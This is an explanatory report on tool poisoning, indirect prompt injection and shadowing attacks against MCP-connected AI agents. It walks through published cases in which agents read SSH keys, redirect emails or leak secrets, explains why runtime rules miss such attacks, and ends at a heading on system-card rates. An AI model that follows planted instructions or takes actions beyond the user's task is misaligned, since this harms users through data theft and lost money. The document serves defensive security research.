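# Tool poisoning and malicious instructions against AI agents, and what predefined runtime rules miss

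## How agents call tools and how runtime rules check them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing a tool call and reading the result. A tool is a function that the agent can call, for example to read a file, send an email or make a payment. Because the agent works from text, people who can add text to its input can sometimes change what it does. *Tool poisoning* means placing malicious instructions in a tool's metadata (its name, description and input format), which the model reads before it calls any tool. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing them in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Both attacks can lead to stolen data and lost money.

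Developers often respond with runtime rules, which are conditions written in advance. Software checks these conditions as the agent acts and allows, blocks or pauses an action accordingly. What a rule can catch depends on when in the agent's working cycle the software checks it and what information is available then.

### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request typed by a user. A program around the model, called the harness, puts the request into a longer text, called the prompt, and sends that to the model. The model generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it generates a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead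 of another call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose the user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model's first call might be a command that prints the file. The file's text then becomes part of the prompt the model uses to choose its second call.

Two features of the loop matter for security. First, the model only generates a description of a call, and the harness executes it, so ordinary software can inspect the call and refuse it before it runs. Second, the prompt accumulates earlier content. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page the agent read at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

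Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, write the choice of each step as a formula:

aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T)

Here aₜ is the next action, G is the objective, T is the set of available tools, and hₜ is the history (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), in which an observation o follows each action a. The function π is the agent's policy, which represents how the model chooses an action. An attacker without access to the model can still influence the inputs T through a tool's description, hₜ through a tool's output, and G through the request itself. The agent's execution trace is the recorded sequence of calls with their inputs and outputs. Its execution flow is the order of the calls and the data that pass between them.

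### How tool descriptions reach the model

A model needs information about a tool before it can choose to call it. Many agents get this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Agents use MCP to discover and call tools on servers that other people may run. The protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), defines two messages for this. The client, on the agent's side, sends `tools/list` to request the tools a server offers. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the inputs and optional fields such as a display title. One example in the specification is a weather tool with a one-line description and a single input, a city name or zip code. To call a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the arguments.

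The definitions enter the model's context between these two messages. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage registration. The host program connects to the servers, collects the names and descriptions of their tools and loads them into the model's context before the user's query arrives. The July 2026 revision of the protocol has since removed the opening handshake between client and server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so registration now amounts to fetching the tool list. A server may also change its list later and notify the client, which can then fetch it again, so the description in the context may no longer be the one the user reviewed.

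Tool definitions come early in the prompt. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools* includes the template that the company's programming interface uses to build a system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start. The template puts tool definitions before the developer's own instructions. In Codex, too, the definitions come before the user's message. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences per tool and calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. Developers write descriptions for the model to act on, so a harness cannot strip them out as a precaution without making the agent worse at its job.

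Some newer harnesses delay loading tool definitions when there are many tools. By default, the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, withholds the full definitions and gives the agent a summary. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* explains that the agent searches for a tool when a task requires one, and up to five of the closest matches load into the context. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, uses a similar method, but only when there are more than roughly 30 tools. Deferral reduces how many descriptions the model reads in a session, but the model still reads a tool's description before calling it, and may well read descriptions of tools it never calls.

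### One stream of text

The model receives tool descriptions, tool results and the user's request in one prompt, which it processes as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). Role tags mark which parts of the sequence are system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning and tool output. Developers train models to follow system instructions over user messages when the two conflict, and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

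Tags control how models interpret text less reliably than that scheme requires. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations to measure which role a model assigns to each token. They trained them on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put a short conversation about gardening entirely inside user tags. For the passages written in the style of a model's reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text. This detailed test used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

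A comparison with SQL injection shows why prompt injection is hard to fix. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant only for data. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which settle in advance which part is the command and which part is data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token. On this view, it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do, rather than only on keeping malicious text away from the model. Runtime rules can be such safeguards, because a rule that inspects the proposed call can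 block it even if the model has treated text from a web page as its user's instruction.

### The parts of a runtime rule

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small programming language for writing runtime rules. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcement steps.

The triggering event determines when the software checks the rule. It can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in the agent's environment, or the end of the task. A predicate is a yes-or-no test, and the rule takes effect only if all its predicates are true. The software can then enforce the rule by stopping the agent, asking the user to inspect the action, running a different action specified by the developer, or having the model re-examine its plan.

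In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent with access to financial tools to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and receives money regularly, so the payment should go through without interruption. But the user may come to know other Bobs, such as a new colleague, and the agent could pay the wrong one. To prevent this, a rule asks the user to confirm whenever the recipient is not a verified family member. A transfer triggers the rule, its one predicate tests whether the recipient is outside the family, and its enforcement step is inspection by the user.

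The rule runs when the agent proposes to pay the son, but the predicate is false, so the transfer proceeds without interruption. When the agent proposes to pay the colleague, the predicate is true and the agent pauses for the user's approval. It completes the transfer if the user approves and abandons it otherwise.

The rule uses only the name of the action, the identity of the recipient and a record of who belongs to the family, which somebody has to compile and keep current. It ignores the amount, so a transfer of $10,000 to the son would pass just as a transfer of $100 does. It also ignores what the agent read before it proposed the payment. AgentSpec's formal definition is wider than this example, since it lets a predicate use the user's request and all the agent's actions so far. But for rules that an action triggers, Wang and colleagues require only the current state and the planned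 action. Developers can write the predicates themselves, as short functions that return true or false, or have a language model generate them.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A rule can list the actions an agent must not take or the actions it may take. If nobody thought of an action, the software allows it under the first kind of rule and blocks it under the second.

A forbidden list allows any action it doesn't cover. One of AgentSpec's sample predicates checks for destructive commands, such as those that delete files, and a rule built on it doesn't affect other commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives an example for AgentCore, its service for running agents, in which a rule disables a refund tool while the other tools keep working.

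When a rule lists what is permitted, an action that nobody foresaw does not go ahead. AgentSpec's rule on pouring water, written for household robots, uses a list of objects that may get wet. A houseplant is on the list but a laptop is not, so the robot stops before pouring water on the laptop. It would also stop before watering a garden bed if the list left it out. AgentCore also denies every action that no rule permits. In an example from AWS, one particular user may process refunds, but only below $500. The Bob rule also uses a permitted list, but it pauses the action instead of refusing it when a recipient is not on the list.

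Commercial systems combine rules that forbid actions with rules that permit them. In AgentCore, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* divides each rule into an effect, a scope and a condition, which correspond roughly to AgentSpec's enforcement, trigger and predicates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks first for rules that deny a call, then for rules that require the user's approval, then for rules that allow the call. It applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific.

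A list of forbidden actions misses any harmful action its author didn't foresee. A list of permitted actions blocks harmless actions its author didn't foresee, and it can also let harm through, because an action can satisfy every condition and still be wrong. For example, a refund of $499 to a fraudster meets the $500 limit. David C warns against text filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. A list of forbidden actions faces a narrower version of this problem because an agent has a limited number of tools, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands widens it again.

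### Measuring a check

Any check on an action has four possible outcomes, and the Bob rule can produce all of them. The rule is correct if it allows a payment to the son that the user wanted, or pauses a payment to the wrong Bob. Pausing a payment that the user intended for a new colleague is a false positive, or false block, although here the user only has to confirm the payment. Allowing a payment to the son that the user never asked for is a false negative, or miss.

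Researchers turn these outcomes into rates. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. A rule stops 15 of the harmful actions and 10 harmless ones.

| | Rule stops it | Rule lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 (false blocks) | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the rule catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The rule also blocks 10 of the 980 harmless actions, or about 1%.

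Overall accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. This rule classifies 985 of the 1,000 actions correctly, or 98.5%, but a check that never stopped anything would score 98%. Precision also depends on how common harm is in the sample. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, and the rule kept the same recall and rate of false blocks, it would stop 150 harmful actions and about 8 harmless ones, raising its precision to about 95%. A test set with a large share of attacks can therefore make a check look more precise than it would be in daily use. These rates also don't measure the size of the harm, so the five misses might all be trivial or might include one that empties a bank account.

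In October 2025, Liu and colleagues introduced TraceAegis, a system that compares an agent's tool calls with its past behaviour. They wrote that existing work typically tries to stop tool poisoning and malicious instructions by defining specific rules in advance and enforcing them at runtime. They argued that a comprehensive set of rules is difficult to design, takes extensive manual effort and still lets harmful actions through, because attacks keep evolving and the rules leave many attack routes uncovered.

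## The attack classes and what each one changes

Published attacks on agents differ mainly in where the malicious instruction enters. The entry point determines who can carry out the attack, when the model reads the instruction, and which part of the execution flow changes, so it also affects which rules could catch the result.

| Where the attack enters | Who controls it | When the model reads it | What it changes |
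|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user, or someone who tricks the user | At the start of the task | Potentially every call |
| Content or tool output | Anyone who can write a page, email or file that the agent reads | After the call that fetches it | Later calls and their arguments |
| Tool metadata | Whoever runs the server, or has broken into it | Before any call | Extra calls, or extra data in the arguments |
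| Metadata changed after approval | Whoever runs the server, or has broken into it | When the client next fetches the tool list | The same, but after the user's review |
| One tool's description, aimed at another tool | Whoever runs one of several connected servers | Before any call | How the agent uses a trusted tool |
| Code inside a tool | The tool's developer | Never | What happens inside a call that looks normal |

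The first five routes work through text that the model reads. Harmful code can work without influencing the model, because it runs after the model has chosen its action.

### From prompt injection to tool poisoning

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term *prompt injection* in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, for attacks that exploit prompts that mix trusted and untrusted text. Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now assume the term means a user tricking a chatbot into doing something embarrassing.

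Early research also assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider with no access to a user's session could control the model by placing text where the application was likely to retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing such text to running arbitrary code, because the text could determine whether and how the application called other programs.

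MCP later gave outsiders another place to put text. On 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs described attacks through tool descriptions and named them tool poisoning. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) classes tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. An outsider supplies the text in both cases, but Wang and colleagues point out in MCPTox that malicious tool output reaches the model after a call, while malicious metadata affects its reasoning before one. Three weeks after the Invariant notice, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) described the same weakness as "line jumping", because the instruction takes effect before the user approves a tool call.

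### The user's own request

In a direct injection, the malicious instruction is in the user's message. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 attack papers collected up to October 2025, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection. Most of the research specific to agents was on indirect injection.

Sometimes the user is the attacker and the victim is the company that runs the agent. For example, a customer might try to get a shop's support agent to issue a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. In other cases the user is the victim. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website added an instruction to text that visitors copied from it. Visitors who pasted the text into ChatGPT delivered the attack without knowing it.

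In direct injection, the instruction arrives with the user's authority and can change the whole task, including which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments. Checking each action against the user's request is of little use, because the request itself calls for the harmful action. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives its rules from the user's stated objective, and it leaves direct injection out of its threat model because the attack requires control of the user's input channel. A fixed limit, such as a $500 cap on refunds, still applies because it doesn't depend on the request.

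### Content and tool output

Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can attempt an indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues distinguish content the application fetches, such as a web page or a code repository, from content the attacker sends, such as an email. The model reads the text only after a tool returns it, so the injection can change any later call but not earlier ones.

Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, handling email, reading an address book and storing notes. They prepared all the content themselves, and no request reached a real system. In one test, an incoming email caused the assistant to make two tool calls that the user never requested. The assistant read the address book and forwarded the email to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same.

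In another test, the model saved part of the malicious text in its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, then followed the attacker's text again. Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that it often kept following a page's instructions for the rest of the conversation. Their attacks on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, were less successful and had much less effect inside larger applications. These tests showed what was possible in early 2023 but did not measure how often the attacks would work.

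The untrusted text may also come from another agent. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that when one agent's output becomes another's input, the second agent may treat passive content as an instruction. Even if a developer trusts every agent in the chain, those agents may still pass along text written by an outsider.

Malicious content can do harm without adding a call. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, separate three effects that need different checks:

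- **An unintended call.** A user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent instead follows an instruction in it to forward the user's files to a stranger.
- **Misdirected data.** A user asks the agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. An instruction in a log file causes the agent to include passwords and other secret settings in the report.
- **Swayed judgment.** An agent that reviews scientific papers gives one too high a score because the paper contains text praising itself.

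A rule on recipients could stop the forwarded files, but it would allow the debugging report, because the tool, the recipient and the order of calls all match what the user asked for. To catch that leak, a check has to trace data from one call into the arguments of another and detect that part of the message came from a file of secrets.

Swayed judgment is harder still to express as a rule. Qu and colleagues define the requirement as

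J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q is the user's query, d is the data the agent has to read, and d ⊕ δ is the same data with some irrelevant text δ inserted. The decision should be the same with or without that text. An inflated review breaks this condition even though the agent makes only the calls the user wanted. A rule that tests calls has nothing to object to, and a rule that tested the score would need to know what the paper deserved.

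### Tool metadata

Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, so an attacker can plant malicious instructions in them by setting up a server or breaking into someone else's. According to Invariant Labs, users tend to miss these instructions because many client programs show them only a simplified version of the description, while the model receives the full text.

In their first experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected the coding agent Cursor to a malicious server offering a tool described as adding two numbers. A request for a sum would normally produce one call with two numbers as arguments. Instead, the agent first read a configuration file that can hold credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. It then called the tool with an extra text argument containing the contents of both files, which sent them to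 the server.

The attack changed the order of calls, by adding file reads before the addition, and it changed the arguments. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call to the adding tool, but the dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key. A runtime rule can inspect the complete arguments. A rule against reading private keys would have stopped the agent before it called the adding tool.

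Rules can also fail when they themselves rely on tool metadata. MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. A March blog post on these hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. If a rule skips confirmation for read-only tools, an attacker who controls the server can use a false hint to avoid confirmation.

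Zhao and colleagues count skill files as a separate channel. A skill is a reusable module that tells an agent how to do a kind of task, combining guidance in ordinary language with directions for using tools. Users can download skills from public repositories. Because a skill consists of instructions, a malicious addition is hard to tell from the legitimate guidance without considering what the user wants done.

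### Metadata changed after approval

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation, but the server can change a tool's description afterwards. Invariant Labs called this a *rug pull*. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer compare it to attacks on the Python Package Index, a public library of software, where someone uploads a harmless package and later adds malicious code.

The model reads the new text once the client fetches the tool list again. That text can change the execution flow in any way that metadata poisoned from the start could. But the user's review, and any automated scan at installation, covered the earlier text.

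The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives users limited protection against this. Under its 2025 specification, change notifications go to the client, and users aren't asked to approve anything. According to the NSA, a server that users already trust can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that entries in MCP's public registry leave out tool definitions, so nobody can use the registry to look up what a description used to say.

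Invariant Labs recommended that clients pin each tool. The client stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved description and compares it with the current description's hash before using the tool. This detects any change in the wording, malicious or harmless, so somebody has to review each routine update or accept false blocks. The hash also doesn't cover the server's code, which can change while the description stays the same.

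### One tool's description and another tool's call

Tool descriptions from all connected servers can end up in one prompt, so text from one server can affect how the model uses a tool from another. Invariant Labs called this *shadowing*. In a second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another bogus tool for adding numbers. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it called the trusted tool but entered the attacker's address as the recipient. The change appeared in the interaction log only in the arguments of that call.

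The agent did not need to call the adding tool, because the attack depends only on the model reading that tool's description. The model reads the tool lists from both servers before it chooses a call, so text from the malicious server can lead it to use a trusted tool for a harmful act. The harness runs that call on the trusted server, with whatever access the user has given that server.

Trail of Bits argued that this undermines two protections in MCP. One is the user's consent before a tool runs, which assumes that a tool can do harm only when the agent calls it. The other is the separation between servers, which fails because the model carries instructions from one to another. In the firm's test, a tool description led the model to alter shell commands so that they also opened the files in the user's home directory to every account on the machine.

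In every MCPTox attack pattern, a legitimate tool performs the harmful act and the poisoned tool never runs. MCPTox distinguishes attacks that hijack a call from attacks that tamper with its arguments. In the first kind, the agent calls a tool the user didn't ask for, such as one that reads a private key before a routine file operation. In the second, it makes the requested call with a changed value, as in the email experiment. MCPTox counts an attack as successful once the legitimate tool has carried out the specified action. If that action is reading a key, the key is then in the model's context, but it still has to leave the user's machine before the attacker has it.

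A rule that permits tools by name would allow the redirected email, because the email tool is trusted. A rule that checks the recipient, like the one about payments to Bob, would pause the email if the attacker's address was not on the approved list. That works well for someone who writes to the same few people, but it would often wrongly block emails from someone who writes to new people every day.

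Security researchers use the word "shadowing" in different ways. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, extends it to instructions that a server places in its tool results, and includes cases where the agent adds a parameter such as a BCC recipient. In *MCP-DPT* (2026), a similar catalogue, tool shadowing means that a malicious tool imitates the name and description of a trusted one. Imitation changes which tool the agent calls. The MCP specification calls for tool names to be unique only within a server, so tools on two servers can have the same name, and a rule that identifies a tool by name alone may approve the wrong one.

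### Harmful code behind a clean description

A tool can also have a harmless description but malicious code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied such tools. They do their damage when an agent calls them, and they have the same access to the user's files as the agent.

An attacker can also hide malicious code inside the tool itself. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a skill for generating images contains hidden code that reads the user's SSH key and sends it to a remote server. The model never reads this code, so it would be exposed even if it perfectly separated instructions from data. The execution trace may show the right tool, called in the right order with the right arguments. A rule that checks the call before it runs would miss the theft, because the call contains only a request for an image. Catching the theft requires controlling what the tool does while it runs,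 for example with a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach.

### Three conditions for data theft

The classes above describe how an attack gets in. In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Whoever controls the content can then trick the agent into reading the data and sending it out.

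Each of these capabilities is useful in ordinary work, and a single email tool can provide all of them. An agent can also send data out without a messaging tool. Willison's examples include loading an image from a web address and offering the user a link to click, since either can carry data to the attacker's server. Untrusted content covers any way an attacker's text could reach the model, so a tool description from an unfamiliar server counts, and an agent can meet this condition without ever opening a web page or an email.

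Willison lists many reported attacks of this kind on commercial products and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. That fits the idea that removing one condition is enough to prevent the theft. But people who combine tools from different suppliers have no single vendor to do this for them. The Model Context Protocol post on tool hints likewise describes risk as a property of the whole session. The danger of a tool for searching email, for example, depends on the agent's other tools.

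The post also quotes a reader's proposal that, once the agent has read untrusted content, the software should either block any action that could send data out or ask the user to approve it. This requires a record of earlier steps, which the simplest rules on single actions don't keep. It also requires information about which tools read private data, which bring in outside text and which can send data out. As of March 2026, MCP's contributors were discussing several proposals for labeling tools this way, though an untrusted server could still supply false labels.

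Willison's three conditions apply to data theft through the model, but other attacks don't need all three. An attacker can get files deleted if the model reads untrusted text and has a tool that can delete them, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. Malicious tool code can steal data even if the model reads nothing untrusted.

### What attackers try to achieve

Zhao and colleagues list five goals for an attacker, and describe the list as extensible:

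- **Data exfiltration:** sending the user's sensitive data to a destination the attacker controls.
- **Unauthorised action:** deleting files, running code or sending messages outside the user's task.
- **Financial manipulation:** redirecting a payment or starting one the user didn't authorise.
- **Privilege escalation:** extending what the agent is able or permitted to do, for example by poisoning metadata so that it can reach more tools.
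- **Persistent compromise:** changing the agent's configuration or skills so that the attacker's influence lasts into future sessions.

The earlier list by Greshake and colleagues included two goals that this one omits: making the model give the user false or biased information, and making the system slow or unusable. Of the 37 papers they surveyed, Wang and colleagues classified 30 as attacks on integrity (mostly hijacking the agent's actions or goals), 4 as attacks on confidentiality and 2 as attacks on availability. Those figures reflect what researchers chose to study and are weak evidence of what criminals attempt.

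The goals also differ in how much evidence they leave in a single call. A payment has an amount and a recipient, and a rule can check both. Persistent compromise may involve only a routine-looking write to a settings file or memory store. In Greshake and colleagues' test with the assistant's notes, the write happened in one session and influenced the assistant again in the next, so a rule applied to either session alone would have covered only part of the attack.

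## Laboratory tests of the attacks

To measure these attacks, researchers write a malicious instruction, put it where an outsider could, give an agent an ordinary task and record what the agent does. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test attacks that place instructions in tool output. InjecAgent simulates a single turn in which the agent reads content, such as a customer review, that contains the instruction. AgentDojo lets the agent work over several turns in an environment that keeps track of changes. Neither covers instructions in tool metadata. Wang and colleagues built MCPTox in 2025 to test that route, and describe it as the first systematic benchmark of tool poisoning.

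### What a success rate measures

A success rate describes how susceptible a model is to one set of attacks under fixed conditions. The damage in daily use depends on other quantities too. In simplified form, the expected loss over a year is

E = N × p × m × L

Here N is the number of times the agent meets a malicious instruction, p is the chance that it proposes the harmful action, m is the share of those actions that any checks miss, and L is the average loss from each missed action. A laboratory test of a model estimates p. It provides no information about N or L, and it provides information about m only if the test includes checks.

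The number of harmful actions agents propose depends on how many malicious instructions they encounter, as well as on p, the share they follow. A service whose agents follow only 0.2% of these instructions will still propose 2,000 harmful actions if they encounter a million. The estimate of p also depends on the attacks in the test, and real attackers write their own. Comparisons between models on the same benchmark are more reliable, because every model faces the same attacks.

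### How MCPTox works

Wang and colleagues started from 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. For each test case, they had language models draft an ordinary user request and the description of a poisoned tool. They then checked by hand that one of the server's genuine tools could perform the harmful act. The poisoned description appeared in the system prompt beside those of the genuine tools, as it would for a user who had connected one trusted server and one malicious one. The researchers sent the request and recorded which tools the model called and with what arguments.

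The tests counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed a harmful call to a legitimate tool, so a call to the poisoned tool itself counted as a failure. They measured only the proposed call, before any runtime rule would check it. The success rates therefore estimate how often a rule would face a harmful call, but not how often it would block one.

The test covered 16 models in 20 settings, because four Qwen3 models from Alibaba ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 34.3%, and the lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b without reasoning.

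Every model refused less than 3% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often. Most attacks that failed did so because the model went on with the user's task as if the malicious text weren't there, so a low attack success rate in MCPTox is poor evidence that a model recognises attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rarely refuse because safety training focuses on harmful content, while each tool call in these attacks is an ordinary use of a trusted tool.

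In another 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues treat this as risky because the agent tried to run an unknown tool. But in 224 of the cases, the user's request matches what the poisoned tool is supposed to do, so an agent that ignored the malicious text might well have called it anyway.

### Altered arguments and checks on tool names

MCPTox contains three kinds of attack, and they did not succeed equally often.

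| Attack | What the harmful call looks like | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered arguments | The tool the user's task needs, with a changed value | 725 | 46.7% |
| Hijacked call, when the request matches the poisoned tool | A genuine tool the task doesn't need | 224 | 36.7% |
| Hijacked call, when the request concerns another tool | A genuine tool the task doesn't need | 548 | 26.7% |

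This order is a problem for a check that looks only at tool names. A rule that permits every tool on the trusted server would let all three kinds through. A stricter rule that permits only the tools the current task needs might stop the agent from reading a private key when the user has asked for the time, but it would miss every altered argument.

Multiplying the number of cases in each row by the success rate gives about 567 successful attacks, of which about 339, or 60%, altered an argument. Even a perfect task-specific check on names would have missed those, because a rule has to check the arguments to catch them. The 60% depends on the mix of cases that Wang and colleagues wrote, and attackers may use a different mix.

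### Weaknesses in the MCPTox figures

MCPTox tests a single turn, so it doesn't show whether an agent that reads a private key then sends it to the attacker. It also leaves out attacks that work through an agent's memory over several conversations.

Wang and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of valid outputs. Some models often fail to produce a usable response, and counting those failures could make them look safe. If a model receives 1,000 cases, gives 600 valid outputs and carries out the attack in 240, the attack success rate is 40%, although only 24% of the cases ended in a harmful call.

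The number of cases is unclear. The abstract of the 2025 preprint gives 1,312, but the paper's table of attack types sums to 1,497. Wang and colleagues give 1,348 in the abstract of the version published in March 2026. This matters because the overall rates depend on the mix of cases. The 72.8% for o1-mini closely matches an average weighted by the counts in the table, where altered arguments make up almost half. Weighting the three kinds of attack equally would give about 67%. The paper reports 36.7% for the first kind of hijacked call, but a simple average of its results by model is about 31%, though the three kinds rank in the same order either way.

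Wording also affects the results. Wang and colleagues reran each case with stock phrases from older attacks added. The two phrases raised the average success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, but one cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on altered arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%. They also moved InjecAgent's malicious instructions, written for tool output, into tool descriptions. There, the instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8b with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a tool result is the latest text in the prompt, while a description is one among many. A model that resists one benchmark's instructions may therefore still follow instructions written for a different part of the prompt.

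None of the attacks was tuned to a particular defence. An attacker who can study a defence and adapt to it will often do better than a fixed test suggests.

### Poisoned descriptions compared with poisoned results

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested attacks through tool metadata and tool output on the same models. The benchmark has 65 user tasks, 304 genuine tools and 405 attack tools made by altering genuine ones. Combining the tasks with the attack tools produced about 2,000 test cases.

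MSB runs the tools, whereas MCPTox can be scored without running them. The researchers decide whether an attack succeeded by examining the agent's workspace afterwards, for example to see whether sensitive data has changed. The success rate is the share of cases in which the attack succeeded, so it doesn't account for an attacker who repeats the same attempt. The average success rate across ten models and twelve types of attack was 40.35%. The table gives results for four of the types.

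| Model | Poisoned description | Tool result posing as the user | Tool result posing as an error | Document fetched by a genuine tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% |
| Average of all ten | 20.2% | 45.7% | 39.2% | 20.0% |

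GPT-5 almost never followed an instruction in a tool result that posed as the user or as an error message, yet it followed nearly half of the poisoned tool descriptions. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5's pattern likely arose because its training to distrust tool output doesn't extend to tool descriptions, which are in or near the system prompt, but MSB doesn't test that explanation. GPT-5 still followed 30% of the instructions in fetched documents, which are also tool output. The published rates for fetched documents are all multiples of 5%, so they probably rest on only about 20 cases per model.

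The rate at which a model follows poisoned tool descriptions can also depend heavily on the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini followed 2.6% of those in MSB and 61.8% of those in MCPTox. The two benchmarks use different instructions and count success differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates were closer, at 52.5% and 59.7%.

The most successful attack in MSB used another part of the metadata, the input format. A malicious tool's input format includes a field for information the tool doesn't need, and the agent fills it in. This worked in 76.5% of cases on average and in 98.75% for GPT-5. In one of the benchmark's examples, the extra information is the name of the language model. Leaking that would do most users little harm, but it counts as much toward the success rate as leaking a password.

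Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence, a small language model trained to recognise risky tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks that the agents completed, from 56.50% to 48.91%. To weigh the two, the benchmark combines them in one score:

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

PUA is the share of user tasks completed under attack, and ASR is the attack success rate. GPT-5 had a PUA of 84.33% and an ASR of 37.17%, which gives a score of about 53%, the highest of the ten. With the defence, its score fell to about 47% because the drop in completed tasks outweighed a small gain in security. Some of that drop came from the attack on input formats, where blocking the unneeded value can leave the tool call incomplete.

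The program around the model can change the result too. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a benchmark with 17 types of attack, covers the platforms Claude, OpenAI and Cursor. Some weaknesses affected all three, but the success rates of attacks from servers and some attacks on the client varied considerably with the host program and the model. A success rate measured in a researcher's own test harness may therefore not hold for a product that uses the same model.

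### Rates in 2026 system cards

The models tested in MCPTox and MSB are now old. More recent rates come from system cards, the reports developers publish about their own tests when they release a model. The rates below are for indirect injection through content and tool output, not tool poisoning.

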